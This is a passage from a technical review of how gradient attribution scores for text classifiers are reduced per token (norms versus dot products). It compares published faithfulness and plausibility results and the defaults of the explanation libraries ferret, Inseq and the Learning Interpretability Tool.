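The results for the CNN and the LSTM are hard to reconcile with the dot product's success on constructed texts. For MAP, the metric itself may explain the discrepancy. Atanasova and colleagues computed the scores for the correct label, so if the model treats a marked word as evidence against that label, a signed score puts the word near the bottom of the ranking. This could easily happen on e-SNLI, where "stick" indicates a contradiction only in combination with the other sentence's mention of empty hands. Sorting by the absolute value of the dot product would have tested this explanation, but the study did not include it.

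That explanation does not account for the masking results. Removing the words that support a label should damage performance faster than removing influential words of either kind, so a good signed score should have an advantage. The dot product had that advantage in the deletion test by Arras and colleagues, but here the L2 norm does better.

Other signed scores also do badly. For BERT on film reviews, a random ranking has an area of 49.26, but Shapley Value Sampling has 65.84 and Occlusion 69.00. Masking Occlusion's top-ranked words therefore does less damage than masking random ones, which is strange because Occlusion directly measures how the output changes when a word is removed. For the CNN on tweets, LIME has an area of 65.78, so the average F1 along the curve was about 0.66, not far below the unmasked model's 0.73. Yet LIME's MAP in the same setting is 0.737, well above chance.

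A mistake in sorting the signed scores, or in choosing the class they refer to, could produce such numbers. But LIME beat the random ranking on BERT for both e-SNLI and tweets, so a simple reversal does not explain every result. Unless the tests are rerun, the masking areas are better evidence for comparing norms with each other than with signed scores.

The masking test is also limited because the paper gives only one area for random masking per dataset, even though the three architectures start from different F1 scores and would have different random curves. On film reviews, BERT's L2 scores are between 49.05 and 50.22, no better than the random score of 49.26. The norms agree with annotators more than twice as well as chance on these reviews, but the masking test gives no evidence that they identify the words BERT relies on.

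### Properties that depend on the size of the scores

MAP and the masking area depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. The other three properties in the study also depend on the size of the scores, so a different reduction can change their results even if the ranking stays the same.

Confidence indication measures how well the model's confidence can be predicted from an explanation. Atanasova and colleagues computed token scores for every class and subtracted the other classes' scores from those of the predicted class. They trained a logistic regression to predict the model's confidence from these differences and reported its average error. BERT is nearly always confident, so a regression can do well by always predicting the average confidence. For this reason, they also reported results after repeating the less confident examples until every level of confidence was equally common.

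This is the property on which the mean does best. For the CNN, the errors of InputXGradient are:

| Dataset | Mean | L2 norm | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.087 |
| Film reviews | 0.071 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Tweets | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The random scores do surprisingly well in the first and last rows. The paper reports only one random baseline for all architectures, and it may not have been computed on the CNN. BERT's high confidence would make the errors of a baseline computed on it small. After rebalancing, the mean's lead over the L2 norm grows, with errors of 0.153 for the mean and 0.225 for the L2 norm on e-SNLI, and 0.135 and 0.248 on tweets.

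The mean's advantage has a plausible mathematical reason. A CNN built from ReLUs and max-pooling is linear in small regions, so each class logit equals the sum of all the tokens' dot products plus a term from the network's constants. The difference between two classes' sums is therefore close to the difference between their logits, which determines the model's confidence. Norms lose this connection because they discard the signs. LayerNorm breaks it in BERT, where the two reductions have almost the same error on e-SNLI, 0.079 for the mean and 0.078 for the L2 norm. This result is no reason to use the dot product for a heatmap, because predicting confidence is a different task from finding important words.

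The remaining two properties concern consistency. Rationale consistency compares pairs of models with the same architecture, including untrained models, on the same text. Two models with similar internal activations should give the tokens similar scores, so the test computes Spearman's rank correlation between the distance in activations and the distance in token scores. Dataset consistency makes the same comparison between pairs of texts in one model, using 2,000 pairs chosen for high word overlap and 2,000 drawn at random from the rest.

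The size of the scores matters here, as well as their order. Suppose one pair of explanations gives two tokens the scores (3, 1) and (4, 1), and another pair gives them (1, 0) and (2.5, 0). If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the distances are 1 and 1.5, so the first pair is more similar. Squaring every score preserves the order of the tokens within each explanation but changes the distances to 7 and 5.25, so the second pair becomes more similar.

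Saliency on the CNN shows the same effect in practice. On e-SNLI, the mean and the L2 norm have the same MAP and nearly the same masking area, but rationale consistency is 0.701 for the mean and 0.819 for the L2 norm. On tweets, it is 0.320 for the mean and 0.499 for the L2 norm. For BERT, the mean has the higher consistency on all three datasets, including 0.356 against 0.297 on e-SNLI. These differences are not evidence that either reduction finds the important words better.

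Some of the consistency results are also hard to trust. For the CNN on film reviews, even random token scores have a rationale consistency of 0.426, so something other than the explanations must affect the measure, possibly the length of the reviews. For BERT on e-SNLI, the dataset consistency of the L2 norm is 0.027 with Saliency and 0.404 with Guided Backpropagation. The 0.027 is probably an error, because the two methods have the same MAP and masking area there.

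Atanasova and colleagues also rescale each of the five properties to run from 0 to 1 and average them. For BERT on e-SNLI, InputXGradient scores 0.364 with the mean and 0.796 with the L2 norm, while LIME scores highest at 0.809. They conclude that gradient-based methods are the best overall and that the alternatives take considerably longer to compute. By their count, Shapley Value Sampling needs about 330 times as much computation as a gradient for BERT on e-SNLI, whereas the mean and the L2 norm need practically the same amount as each other. However, the average gives equal weight to agreement with annotators, faithfulness and the prediction of confidence, so the separate scores are more useful for choosing a reduction for a heatmap.

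## Tests across languages and with retraining

Masking tests run a classifier on texts with many masked tokens, which are unlike anything in its training data. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing a model's explanation of a sentence with its explanation of the sentence's translation. The L2 norm did much better than the mean in this test, except where the software took absolute values before averaging. Norms also did better than the dot product for transformers in tests that dealt with the masking problem by retraining the model or by training it to accept masks.

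### Explanations of a text and its translation

The test builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A translation is a similar input that a person could have written. If a multilingual model relies on "8pm" in an English sentence, a faithful method should also give a high score to "20 Uhr" in the German version.

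Zaman and Belinkov used natural language inference, the sentence-pair task of e-SNLI. They fine-tuned two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R base, on English sentence pairs, with three random seeds each. The test texts came from XNLI, which contains the same pairs in 15 languages. For each English pair and its translation, they

- scored every word in both versions,
- matched the words with an automatic alignment program,
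- gave each English word the summed scores of its foreign counterparts, so "8pm" received the score of "20" plus that of "Uhr",
- computed Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the English scores.

With ω for the English scores of text i, ω̄ for the sums carried over from language c, and r for Spearman's correlation, the result is the average

$$\rho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r\big(\omega^{(i)},\,\bar\omega^{(i)}_c\big) ,$$

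where M is the number of texts and c runs over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. When the experimenters matched words at random instead, the correlations fell to nearly zero.

They also ran two erasure tests on the English texts. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the top-ranked words are removed (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain (lower is better). They averaged each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. To measure plausibility, they followed Atanasova and colleagues in computing mean average precision (MAP) on e-SNLI, using three English BERT models.

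### The mean against the L2 norm

Each cell in the table gives the result for the score of the top predicted class, then for the training loss.

| Method and reduction | Correlation across languages | MAP | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean of absolute values | 0.568 / 0.568 | 0.653 / 0.655 | 0.308 / 0.302 | 0.259 / 0.258 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.566 / 0.567 | 0.653 / 0.655 | 0.316 / 0.301 | 0.264 / 0.264 |
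| Gradient, signed mean | 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.413 / 0.414 | 0.285 / 0.285 | 0.274 / 0.290 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | 0.720 / 0.721 | 0.651 / 0.653 | 0.315 / 0.298 | 0.248 / 0.268 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | 0.059 / 0.076 | 0.395 / 0.397 | 0.295 / 0.307 | 0.281 / 0.278 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.610 / 0.564 | 0.633 / 0.599 | 0.310 / 0.316 | 0.267 / 0.280 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.188 / 0.244 | 0.473 / 0.465 | 0.304 / 0.293 | 0.286 / 0.231 |

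The labels in the first and third rows differ from those in the paper. Zaman and Belinkov call the first row "Saliency" with the mean, but their formula takes the absolute value of each derivative before averaging, so it ranks words exactly as the L1 norm does. They used the Captum library and note the resemblance to L1, which supports reading the "Saliency" results from Atanasova and colleagues the same way.

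The third row is "Guided Backpropagation" with the mean. The method's L2 results match the plain gradient's to every printed digit, so its mean is almost certainly the signed mean of the plain gradient, as in the study by Atanasova and colleagues. The correlation of 0.003 between a text and its translation could come from rounding errors or ordinary cancellation.

The L1 and L2 norms again give nearly identical results, differing by about 0.001 in correlation and not at all in MAP. The gap between the norms and the signed scores is far larger than any variation between seeds. For gradient-times-input, switching from the mean (which ranks words as the dot product does) to the L2 norm raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.72 and the MAP from about 0.40 to 0.65.

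Zaman and Belinkov recommend gradient-times-input with the L2 norm for faithfulness and the plain gradient with either norm for plausibility. But the MAP of gradient-times-input with the L2 norm is only 0.002 below the plain gradient's, so on these figures a developer would lose almost nothing by using it for both.

The erasure tests show no such clear pattern. On mBERT, with the top class score, the L2 norm of gradient-times-input has a comprehensiveness of 0.314, against 0.266 for the mean. On XLM-R, the mean is slightly higher, at 0.323 against 0.316. The standard deviations between seeds are 0.011 and 0.021, respectively. The standard deviation of the results across all methods is 0.25 for the translation test, but 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from the unnatural inputs hides the differences between methods.

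### Class score or loss

For norms of a single gradient, switching the output from the top class score to the loss hardly affects correlation or plausibility. The correlation changes by less than 0.001 and the MAP by 0.002. In the translation test, the correlation changes more for signed scores. Using the loss raises it from 0.059 to 0.076 for the dot product, from 0.188 to 0.244 for the mean of integrated gradients, and from 0.148 to 0.205 for occlusion, which is also a signed score.

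A likely reason is that the model sometimes classifies a pair and its translation differently. Its accuracy was 81 to 84 per cent in English and 70 to 79 per cent in the four other languages. If it predicts "contradiction" for the English pair and "neutral" for the German one, the top class scores explain two different decisions. The loss is always computed against the correct label, which is the same in both languages. This problem affects norms less because they ignore the direction of a word's effect.

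With integrated gradients, using the class score rather than the loss as the output raises the correlation for the L2 norm and lowers it for the mean, but the L2 norm is well ahead with either output. The best reduction changes with the output only in the erasure tests. With gradient-times-input, for example, comprehensiveness is better with the L2 norm for the class score and with the mean for the loss, but both gaps are about 0.02 or less.

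### Agreement between languages without a prediction

A wide spread between methods does not prove that the translation test ranks them correctly. One of the scores that Zaman and Belinkov tested is the L2 norm of the word's embedding, which uses no gradient and cannot reflect what the later layers do with the word or which class the model predicts. Its correlation across languages is 0.697, higher than the plain gradient's 0.566 and close to the best result in the study.

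The test therefore measures consistency, and a score can be consistent without being faithful. Embeddings of matching words may have similar lengths in different languages, perhaps because words that are common in one language tend to be common in others. Gradient-times-input includes the embedding as a factor, so part of its lead over the plain gradient may come from this similarity in length. The embedding norm does much worse on plausibility, with a MAP of 0.437, so the gradient adds information that annotators agree with.

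A faithful explanation can also differ between languages. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that a model may rely on different cues in each language. For example, a model might learn from its English training data that "nobody" signals a contradiction, but not treat the German "niemand" the same way. A test that rewards agreement between languages would then give a lower score to a method that correctly reports this difference.

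The results for languages the model handles less well fit this objection. Averaged over all methods, the correlation with English is 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. Across these seven languages, the correlation with English rises with the model's accuracy (r = 0.83). A low correlation may therefore mean that the model handles the language differently from English, so comparing reductions is safest in languages it handles well.

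Plausibility is harder to compare across languages because the human annotations in e-SNLI are in English. Zaman and Belinkov made a multilingual dataset, e-XNLI, by marking the English words with high gradient L2 norms and using word alignment to transfer the marks to 14 other languages. People checked and corrected the marks on 30 examples in each of four languages, and the F1 score between the automatic and corrected marks ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.85 for Russian. But e-XNLI is not a fair test of the L2 norm against other reductions, because the L2 norm was used to choose the marked words. Scoring the English words with the same mBERT L2 norms gives a MAP of 1.0 by construction.

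### The objection to masked texts

Ordinary masking may lower a classifier's performance merely because the masked text is unlike the text it was trained on. Masked language models such as BERT are pretrained with typically only about 15 per cent of tokens masked, and ordinary fine-tuning masks none, but a masking curve can run to 100 per cent.

Madsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure. When every token is masked, a classifier has only the length of the text to go on, but it could still match the score of always guessing the most common class. The normally fine-tuned models scored lower than that. The masks themselves had led to wrong answers, so a drop in performance at high masking rates is poor evidence that the masked words were important.

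Comparing each method with random masking removes only part of the problem. Both texts have the same number of gaps, but gaps may disrupt the model's predictions more in some positions than in others.

### Retraining after removal

One reply is to train a new model on the masked texts, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Image researchers had introduced this procedure as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens, retrained the classifier and measured its performance, then continued in steps of 10 per cent. If a method finds important words, the retrained model should do worse than one trained on randomly masked texts.

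Redundant words can spoil this comparison. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may use only "great", and a faithful method will rank only "great" highly. A model retrained without "great" can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores with each retrained model before masking more words, and called the procedure Recursive ROAR. A faithful method should rank "liked" highly in the next round.

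They summarised each curve in one number. If p(q) is the performance after masking the top q per cent and b(q) the performance after masking q per cent at random, the relative area is

$$\text{relative area} = 100 \times \frac{\int_0^{100} \big(b(q)-p(q)\big)\,dq}{\int_0^{100} \big(b(q)-b(100)\big)\,dq} .$$

A result of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that the first masking step already destroyed all the information in the text. The study covered eight datasets and two models, an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa base, with five seeds each. It compared the L2 norm of the gradient with the dot product:

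| Dataset | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, dot product | RoBERTa, L2 norm | RoBERTa, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 18.7 | −10.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial stories) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
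| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 |

On RoBERTa, the L2 norm does better than the dot product on all eight datasets, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap on five of them. On the LSTM, each rule leads on four datasets. The dot product is clearly ahead on both sentiment datasets, and the L2 norm is clearly ahead on SNLI and Diabetes and narrowly ahead on bAbI-3. The intervals overlap on the other three. In the planted-token tests, the norms also did better on BERT, but the dot product usually did better on an LSTM. Because two such different tests agree on transformers, the artificial tokens are less likely to have caused the norms' lead there.

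The "L2 norm" here is not the one in the other studies. Madsen and colleagues describe differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector, which gives a token one derivative for every item in the vocabulary. Each derivative is the dot product of the token gradient g with that item's embedding e_v, so the score is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{v} (g \cdot e_v)^2} .$$

This can rank tokens differently from the ordinary L2 norm. In a vocabulary of two items with embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 1), a token with gradient (1, 0) scores 3 and one with gradient (0, 2) scores 2, though their ordinary L2 norms are 1 and 2. The results support ignoring the sign and considering many directions at once, but support the ordinary L2 norm only indirectly. The dot product is the same in both versions.

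Retraining also requires a new model for each masking level, so the test evaluates an architecture and a dataset, and cannot check the explanations of one particular classifier. Masking can also leak the label. Because the scores explain the correct label, a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. It should be worst for signed scores, since an unsigned score would tend to mask "bad" in both kinds of review.

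### Models that accept masks

The other response is to train the classifier to handle missing tokens. In the 2023 study, Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with masks in half of each training batch, masking each text in that half at a random rate between 0 and 100 per cent. Performance on unmasked texts did not drop, and with all tokens masked the models matched the baseline of always predicting the most common class. In a statistical test on the models' internal values, the masked texts were also consistent with the training data in nearly all cases, though such a test can never prove consistency.

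These models need no retraining, so the researchers could mask tokens, recompute the scores and mask again on the same classifier they wanted to explain. They tested 16 datasets and, unlike in the retraining study, reported both norms and both versions of the dot product. They again took the norms over the vocabulary. The table gives the relative area for RoBERTa base on eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | L2 norm | L1 norm | Dot product, absolute | Dot product, signed |
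|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 40.4 | 40.3 | 23.5 | −12.2 |
| IMDB | 47.8 | 47.8 | 24.7 | −6.2 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 62.2 | 44.8 | 9.2 |
| Quora question pairs | 40.0 | 40.0 | 24.5 | −7.3 |
| Anemia | 62.1 | 62.2 | 43.2 | 25.1 |
| Diabetes | 91.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 | 51.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 60.5 |
| bAbI-2 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 65.7 |

The L1 and L2 norms differ by less than one point on every dataset. Both beat the absolute dot product on 15 of the 16 datasets. The exception is bAbI-3, where the dot product scored 101.2 and the L2 norm scored 97.3. The norms also led on RoBERTa large, which has 355 million parameters.

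Ranking words by the absolute value of the dot product improves its scores on all 16 datasets. Neither Bastings and colleagues nor Atanasova and colleagues tried this. On eight of the datasets, the signed version scored below zero, which means that masking its top-ranked words did less damage than masking words at random. Much of the dot product's poor results on transformers therefore comes from keeping the sign, but the absolute version's remaining shortfall must have another cause.

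The test does not penalise signed measures. When Madsen and colleagues masked each word in turn and recorded the change in the output, the signed changes scored 171.3 on SST2 and their absolute values only 54.9. A signed measure can score above 100 because removing all the support for the correct class may push the model to the wrong one, which is worse than having no information. Signed integrated gradients also did well, with 105.6. Only the single-gradient dot product failed, as the algebra of LayerNorm would suggest. Integrated gradients depend less on a local approximation, so it is unclear why they did no better than the dot product in most of the planted-token tests on BERT.

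Signed one-word masking is among the best methods here, but in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, Occlusion did worse than random for BERT on film reviews. This strengthens the suspicion that unfamiliar inputs or a sorting mistake distorted the earlier masking results for signed scores.

A mask-tolerant model differs from one given ordinary fine-tuning, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that tolerance to masking makes gradients more faithful. The L2 norm's relative area on SST2 was 40.4 with the mask-tolerant model and 26.1 with retraining, but leakage may account for part of the difference. They leave models that read text only from left to right, the usual design of chatbots, to future work.

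### What annotators were told to mark

Human rationales avoid masks, but they depend on who marks the words and what instructions they get. Chiang and Lee (2022) tested this in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers marked the important words in each of 100 film-review sentences from SST2 and 100 multiple-choice questions.

The site gives each worker an approval rate, the share of past tasks that clients accepted. When Chiang and Lee admitted anyone with a rate above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the annotations for the questions had no marked word, although the instructions stated that clients would reject such work. When they required a rate above 95 per cent, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent, but some workers still marked only the first word or scattered marks over words like "the". For the remaining experiments,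 they picked reliable workers by hand.

Even these workers marked different words depending on their instructions. They marked 21 per cent of each review sentence when asked to mark words whose removal would lower their confidence in the answer, and 45 per cent when shown examples with whole phrases marked.

The instructions also changed which explanation method scored best. Chiang and Lee scored BERT's tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient and of integrated gradients, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The plain gradient stayed between 0.39 and 0.42 under all seven sets of instructions. Integrated gradients ranged from 0.34 with the whole-phrase examples, below the plain gradient, to 0.47 with the removal instruction, above it.

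The experiment used only the L2 norm, so it cannot show whether instructions would also change how the reductions rank. It is still relevant to the e-SNLI results because, according to Chiang and Lee, the e-SNLI paper does not report how its workers were selected. Careless marking does not favor any particular method, so it should shrink the gap between two reductions more often than it creates one. The gap in MAP between the L2 norm (0.65) and the signed mean (0.41) is therefore probably real. A difference of 0.002, such as the one between the plain gradient and gradient-times-input, is too small to guide a choice.

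## What software and recent studies use

Most people who make heatmaps use a software library's default reduction. These defaults differ, and one library may use the same method name for a signed score that another uses for an unsigned score. Some libraries also merge word pieces into words, which is a second reduction that can change the ranking again.

### Defaults in five tools

ferret is a Python library for explaining transformer classifiers. Its "Gradient" explainer multiplies the gradient of a class's logit by the embedding and sums the entries, so the default score is the dot product, with its sign. If the user switches the multiplication off, ferret sums the output of Captum's Saliency method, which takes absolute values by default, and the score becomes the L1 norm. One setting therefore controls both the weighting by the embedding and the sign.

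The score's sign is relative to class 1 unless the user picks another class. If class 1 is "positive", a word that led the model to classify a review as negative should get a negative score, even though it supports the model's prediction.

Inseq explains text-generating models by scoring, for each generated token, the tokens that came before it. For gradient methods, it takes the L2 norm by default and then rescales the result. In Inseq's *gradient attribution* (2021), the "saliency" method uses the plain gradient, while "input_x_gradient" multiplies the gradient by the embedding first. The L2 norm removes the sign from both.

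A comment in Inseq's code describes the default reduction first as a mean and then as a sum, but the class that stores gradient scores overrides it with the L2 norm. A user who reads only the comment would therefore wrongly expect a signed score. This code predates version 0.7.0, released in February 2026, so the default may have changed in newer versions.

*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's browser-based Learning Interpretability Tool, presents two single-gradient scores side by side. "Grad L2 Norm" runs from 0 to 1 and "Grad · Input" from −1 to 1. Neither raw score is confined to its range, so the tool must rescale them. The tutorial advises against relying on Grad · Input for its example model because the model is not an LSTM. This advice agrees with the planted-shortcut results.

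The documentation for two other tools does not fully specify the reduction. Interpreto's *Saliency* cites Simonyan and colleagues, who used plain derivatives, but by default it multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Its documentation gives a norm only as an example of how to reduce the vector. AllenNLP, an older library, differentiates the loss and normalises the result, but its documentation does not specify whether the scores keep their sign.

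| Tool and method | Multiplies by embedding | Sign | Rescales scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ferret, Gradient | Yes | Kept | Not in the explainer itself |
| Inseq, saliency | No | Lost | Yes |
| Inseq, input_x_gradient | Yes | Lost | Yes |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, Grad L2 Norm | No | Lost | Yes |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, Grad · Input | Yes | Kept | Yes |
| Interpreto, Saliency | Yes | Not documented | Not documented |
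| AllenNLP, SimpleGradient | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |

Rescaling keeps the tokens' ranking but hides differences in gradient size between texts. If three tokens score 10, 5 and 5 in one text and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 in another, dividing by the total gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in both. The two heatmaps have identical colours, although the second text's gradients are 100 times smaller.

### One method name, two rankings

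Tokens A, B and C from the earlier example show how much the choice of library can matter. The second column gives the vectors produced by multiplying each token's gradient by its embedding, entry by entry. ferret then sums the entries of each vector, while Inseq takes the vector's L2 norm.

| Token | Gradient times input | ferret's sum | Inseq's L2 norm before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−5, 0, 0, 0) | −5 | 5 |
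| B | (2, 2, 0, −2) | 2 | 3.46 |
| C | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2.45 |
| Order | | C, B, A | A, B, C |

The two rankings are exact opposites, yet a paper could describe either score as "input times gradient". Few people will run both libraries on the same classifier, because the libraries are mainly for different kinds of model. Someone is more likely to confuse the two scores when comparing published results or copying a method from one project to another.

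An example in a copy of Inseq's README on ecosyste.ms uses this method to examine why GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would continue "The manager went home because" with "he" rather than "she". It takes the gradient of the difference between the two words' probabilities. With the default L2 norm, a high score for "manager" would show that the word strongly affects the choice, but not which pronoun it favours.

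The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial misreads an unsigned score in a similar way. In a negative film review, "actress" and "her" have high scores under both the L2 norm and integrated gradients, and the tutorial takes both scores as signs that the words support the negative label. The L2 norm cannot show whether a word supports or opposes a label. LIME gave the two words small negative scores.

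The tutorial then replaces "actress" with "actor" and "her" with "his", and the model's prediction and confidence hardly change. This result is better evidence about gender bias in that review than any of the three scores, because "actress" can have a large gradient norm even if replacing it with "actor" barely changes the output.

### From word pieces to words

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, a reader usually still wants one score for the whole word. Suppose a review contains three critical words whose pieces have the following L1 norms:

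| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unwatchable | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| overlong | 5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 5 |
| dull | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

"Unwatchable", which is split into three pieces, ranks first when the scores of a word's pieces are summed and last when they are averaged. "Dull" ranks first by the mean, and "overlong" ranks first by the maximum. Interpreto reports whole words by default and averages the scores of their pieces, but it also offers the sum, the maximum and other rules. Inseq can optionally merge pieces by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, which is the maximum if scores are unsigned. ferret's explainer returns the pieces unmerged.

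Summing scores over a word's pieces has the clearest mathematical meaning for L1 norms and dot products. The summed L1 norms equal the L1 norm of the whole word's gradient, and the summed dot products equal the predicted effect of removing all the pieces together. For L2 norms, the whole word's norm is the square root of the summed squares. If the scores in the table are L2 norms, this gives 3.7 for "unwatchable", 5.0 for "overlong" and 4 for "dull".

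However, the sum favours words with many pieces. A surname split into four pieces that each score 1 totals 4, the same as "dull", even if unimportant tokens typically score 1. The mean corrects for this but dilutes the score of a word whose meaning depends on one piece, such as the "un" in "unwatchable".

When scores are signed, the choice of aggregation can change the sign of the result. Inseq's documentation gives the example of three pieces with scores 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. Their sum is −0.3 and their mean is −0.1, but their ordinary maximum is 0.3. Inseq's rule keeps the score with the largest absolute value, −0.7. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) lists the ordinary maximum and this rule as separate options, "max" and "absmax".

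The order of the two reductions can also matter. If a word's two pieces have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), taking the norms first and adding them gives 6, but adding the vectors first gives (0, 0), whose norm is 0. With the dot product, both orders give the same result as long as each piece's gradient is first multiplied by that piece's own embedding.

### Scoring whole passages

The same choice has larger effects on passages. Suppose one passage has 200 tokens, one scoring 50 and the rest scoring 1, and another has 10 tokens that each score 2. The first has the higher maximum (50 against 2) but the lower mean (about 1.2 against 2).

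*GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules in systems where several language-model agents pass text to one another. When such a system makes a mistake, its developer needs to know which agent's text caused it. The method differentiates the probability of an agent's output with respect to the embeddings of each text the agent received. It then scores each text by the mean or maximum, over its tokens, of either the gradient's L1 norm or the gradient's dot product with the input.

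By default, the method keeps only the highest-scoring input text for each output. It traces the chain of influence back from the final answer, and GPT-4 uses these traces to rewrite the agents' prompts. The probability of a long output is tiny, but it scales the gradients of all the input texts equally, so it does not affect the comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested the rules with two open models, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The first benchmark, MultiWOZ, consists of dialogues about booking hotels, trains and similar services. For MultiWOZ, the table lists joint goal accuracy (how well the system tracks what the user wants), then the success score (whether the system provides the requested information). For τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the table lists the overall reward.

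| Rule | MultiWOZ, Qwen | MultiWOZ, Llama | τ-bench, Qwen | τ-bench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting prompts | 28.9 / 80.0 | 24.3 / 57.0 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| L1 norm, mean | 54.4 / 94.0 | 28.6 / 7.0 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| L1 norm, maximum | 53.0 / 95.0 | 36.7 / 54.0 | 24.3 | 9.6 |
| Dot product, mean | 51.9 / 83.0 | 39.0 / 59.0 | 24.3 | 8.7 |
| Dot product, maximum | 51.0 / 86.0 | 38.9 / 62.0 | 17.4 | 9.6 |

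On MultiWOZ, the L1 norm performs better with Qwen and the dot product performs better with Llama. On τ-bench, neither rule is consistently better. The τ-bench percentages are consistent with a test set of 115 conversations, and if so, scores of 8.7% and 9.6% differ by only one conversation.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the traces on MultiWOZ included the agents responsible for the dialogue's topics. The two L1 rules were the most accurate for both models, and the researchers say this is why those rules gave the best results. That explanation fits Qwen but not Llama, for which the dot product led to better prompts despite its less accurate traces.

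The final scores also depend on how well GPT-4 rewrites the prompts. With Llama and the mean L1 norm, the success score fell from 57 to 7, which one bad rewrite could explain. The MultiWOZ test had only 100 dialogues, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The results are therefore weak evidence for choosing a reduction, even for this purpose.

### Gradient norms on a decoder-only classifier

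Left-to-right models, such as those behind chatbots, are also called decoder-only. To use one as a classifier, developers usually apply the classification layer to the last token's vector, which can draw on all the earlier tokens. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) tested gradient scores on such a classifier, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, as well as on BERT and DeBERTa.

The paper's own method uses no gradients. It applies the classification layer to each token's final vector, takes the logit of the predicted class, and multiplies it by the L2 norm of the token's input embedding. This norm tends to be larger for rare words, which usually carry more information. The calculation needs one forward pass. For 512-token texts on BERT, it took 0.36 seconds, compared with 0.78 seconds for a plain gradient.

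The baselines were the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, all reduced with the L1 norm. For gradient-times-input, the score is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the products, not the dot product. The table gives the LLaMA 2 results on three datasets, with comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better).

| Score | SST2 | MultiNLI | QNLI |
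|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 / 0.241 | 0.421 / 0.404 | 0.284 / 0.285 |
| Gradient, L1 | 0.216 / 0.260 | 0.364 / 0.413 | 0.334 / 0.236 |
| Gradient-times-input, L1 | 0.236 / 0.230 | 0.442 / 0.365 | 0.353 / 0.205 |
| Integrated gradients, L1 | 0.220 / 0.256 | 0.448 / 0.442 | 0.336 / 0.228 |
| Embedding L2 norm alone | 0.299 / 0.210 | 0.420 / 0.315 | 0.272 / 0.241 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 / 0.177 | 0.519 / 0.432 | 0.363 / 0.247 |

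The L1 norm of the plain gradient does worse than a random order on both measures for SST2 and MultiNLI. It also does worse on STS-B, a sentence-similarity dataset. But on BERT, the same score beats the random order on all four datasets, with a comprehensiveness of 0.331 against 0.245 on SST2. Norms that work well on BERT may therefore not work well on decoder-only models.

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding before taking the L1 norm improves both measures for LLaMA 2 on all four datasets, but the results for BERT are mixed.

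The difference between BERT and LLaMA 2 has more than one possible cause. Abbasi and colleagues replaced tokens with masks for BERT but deleted them for LLaMA 2, which has no mask token, so the two models received different kinds of damaged text. LLaMA 2's gradients may also be large at certain positions, such as the start of the text, regardless of the word there. Averaging the scores at each position over many texts would show whether this happens.

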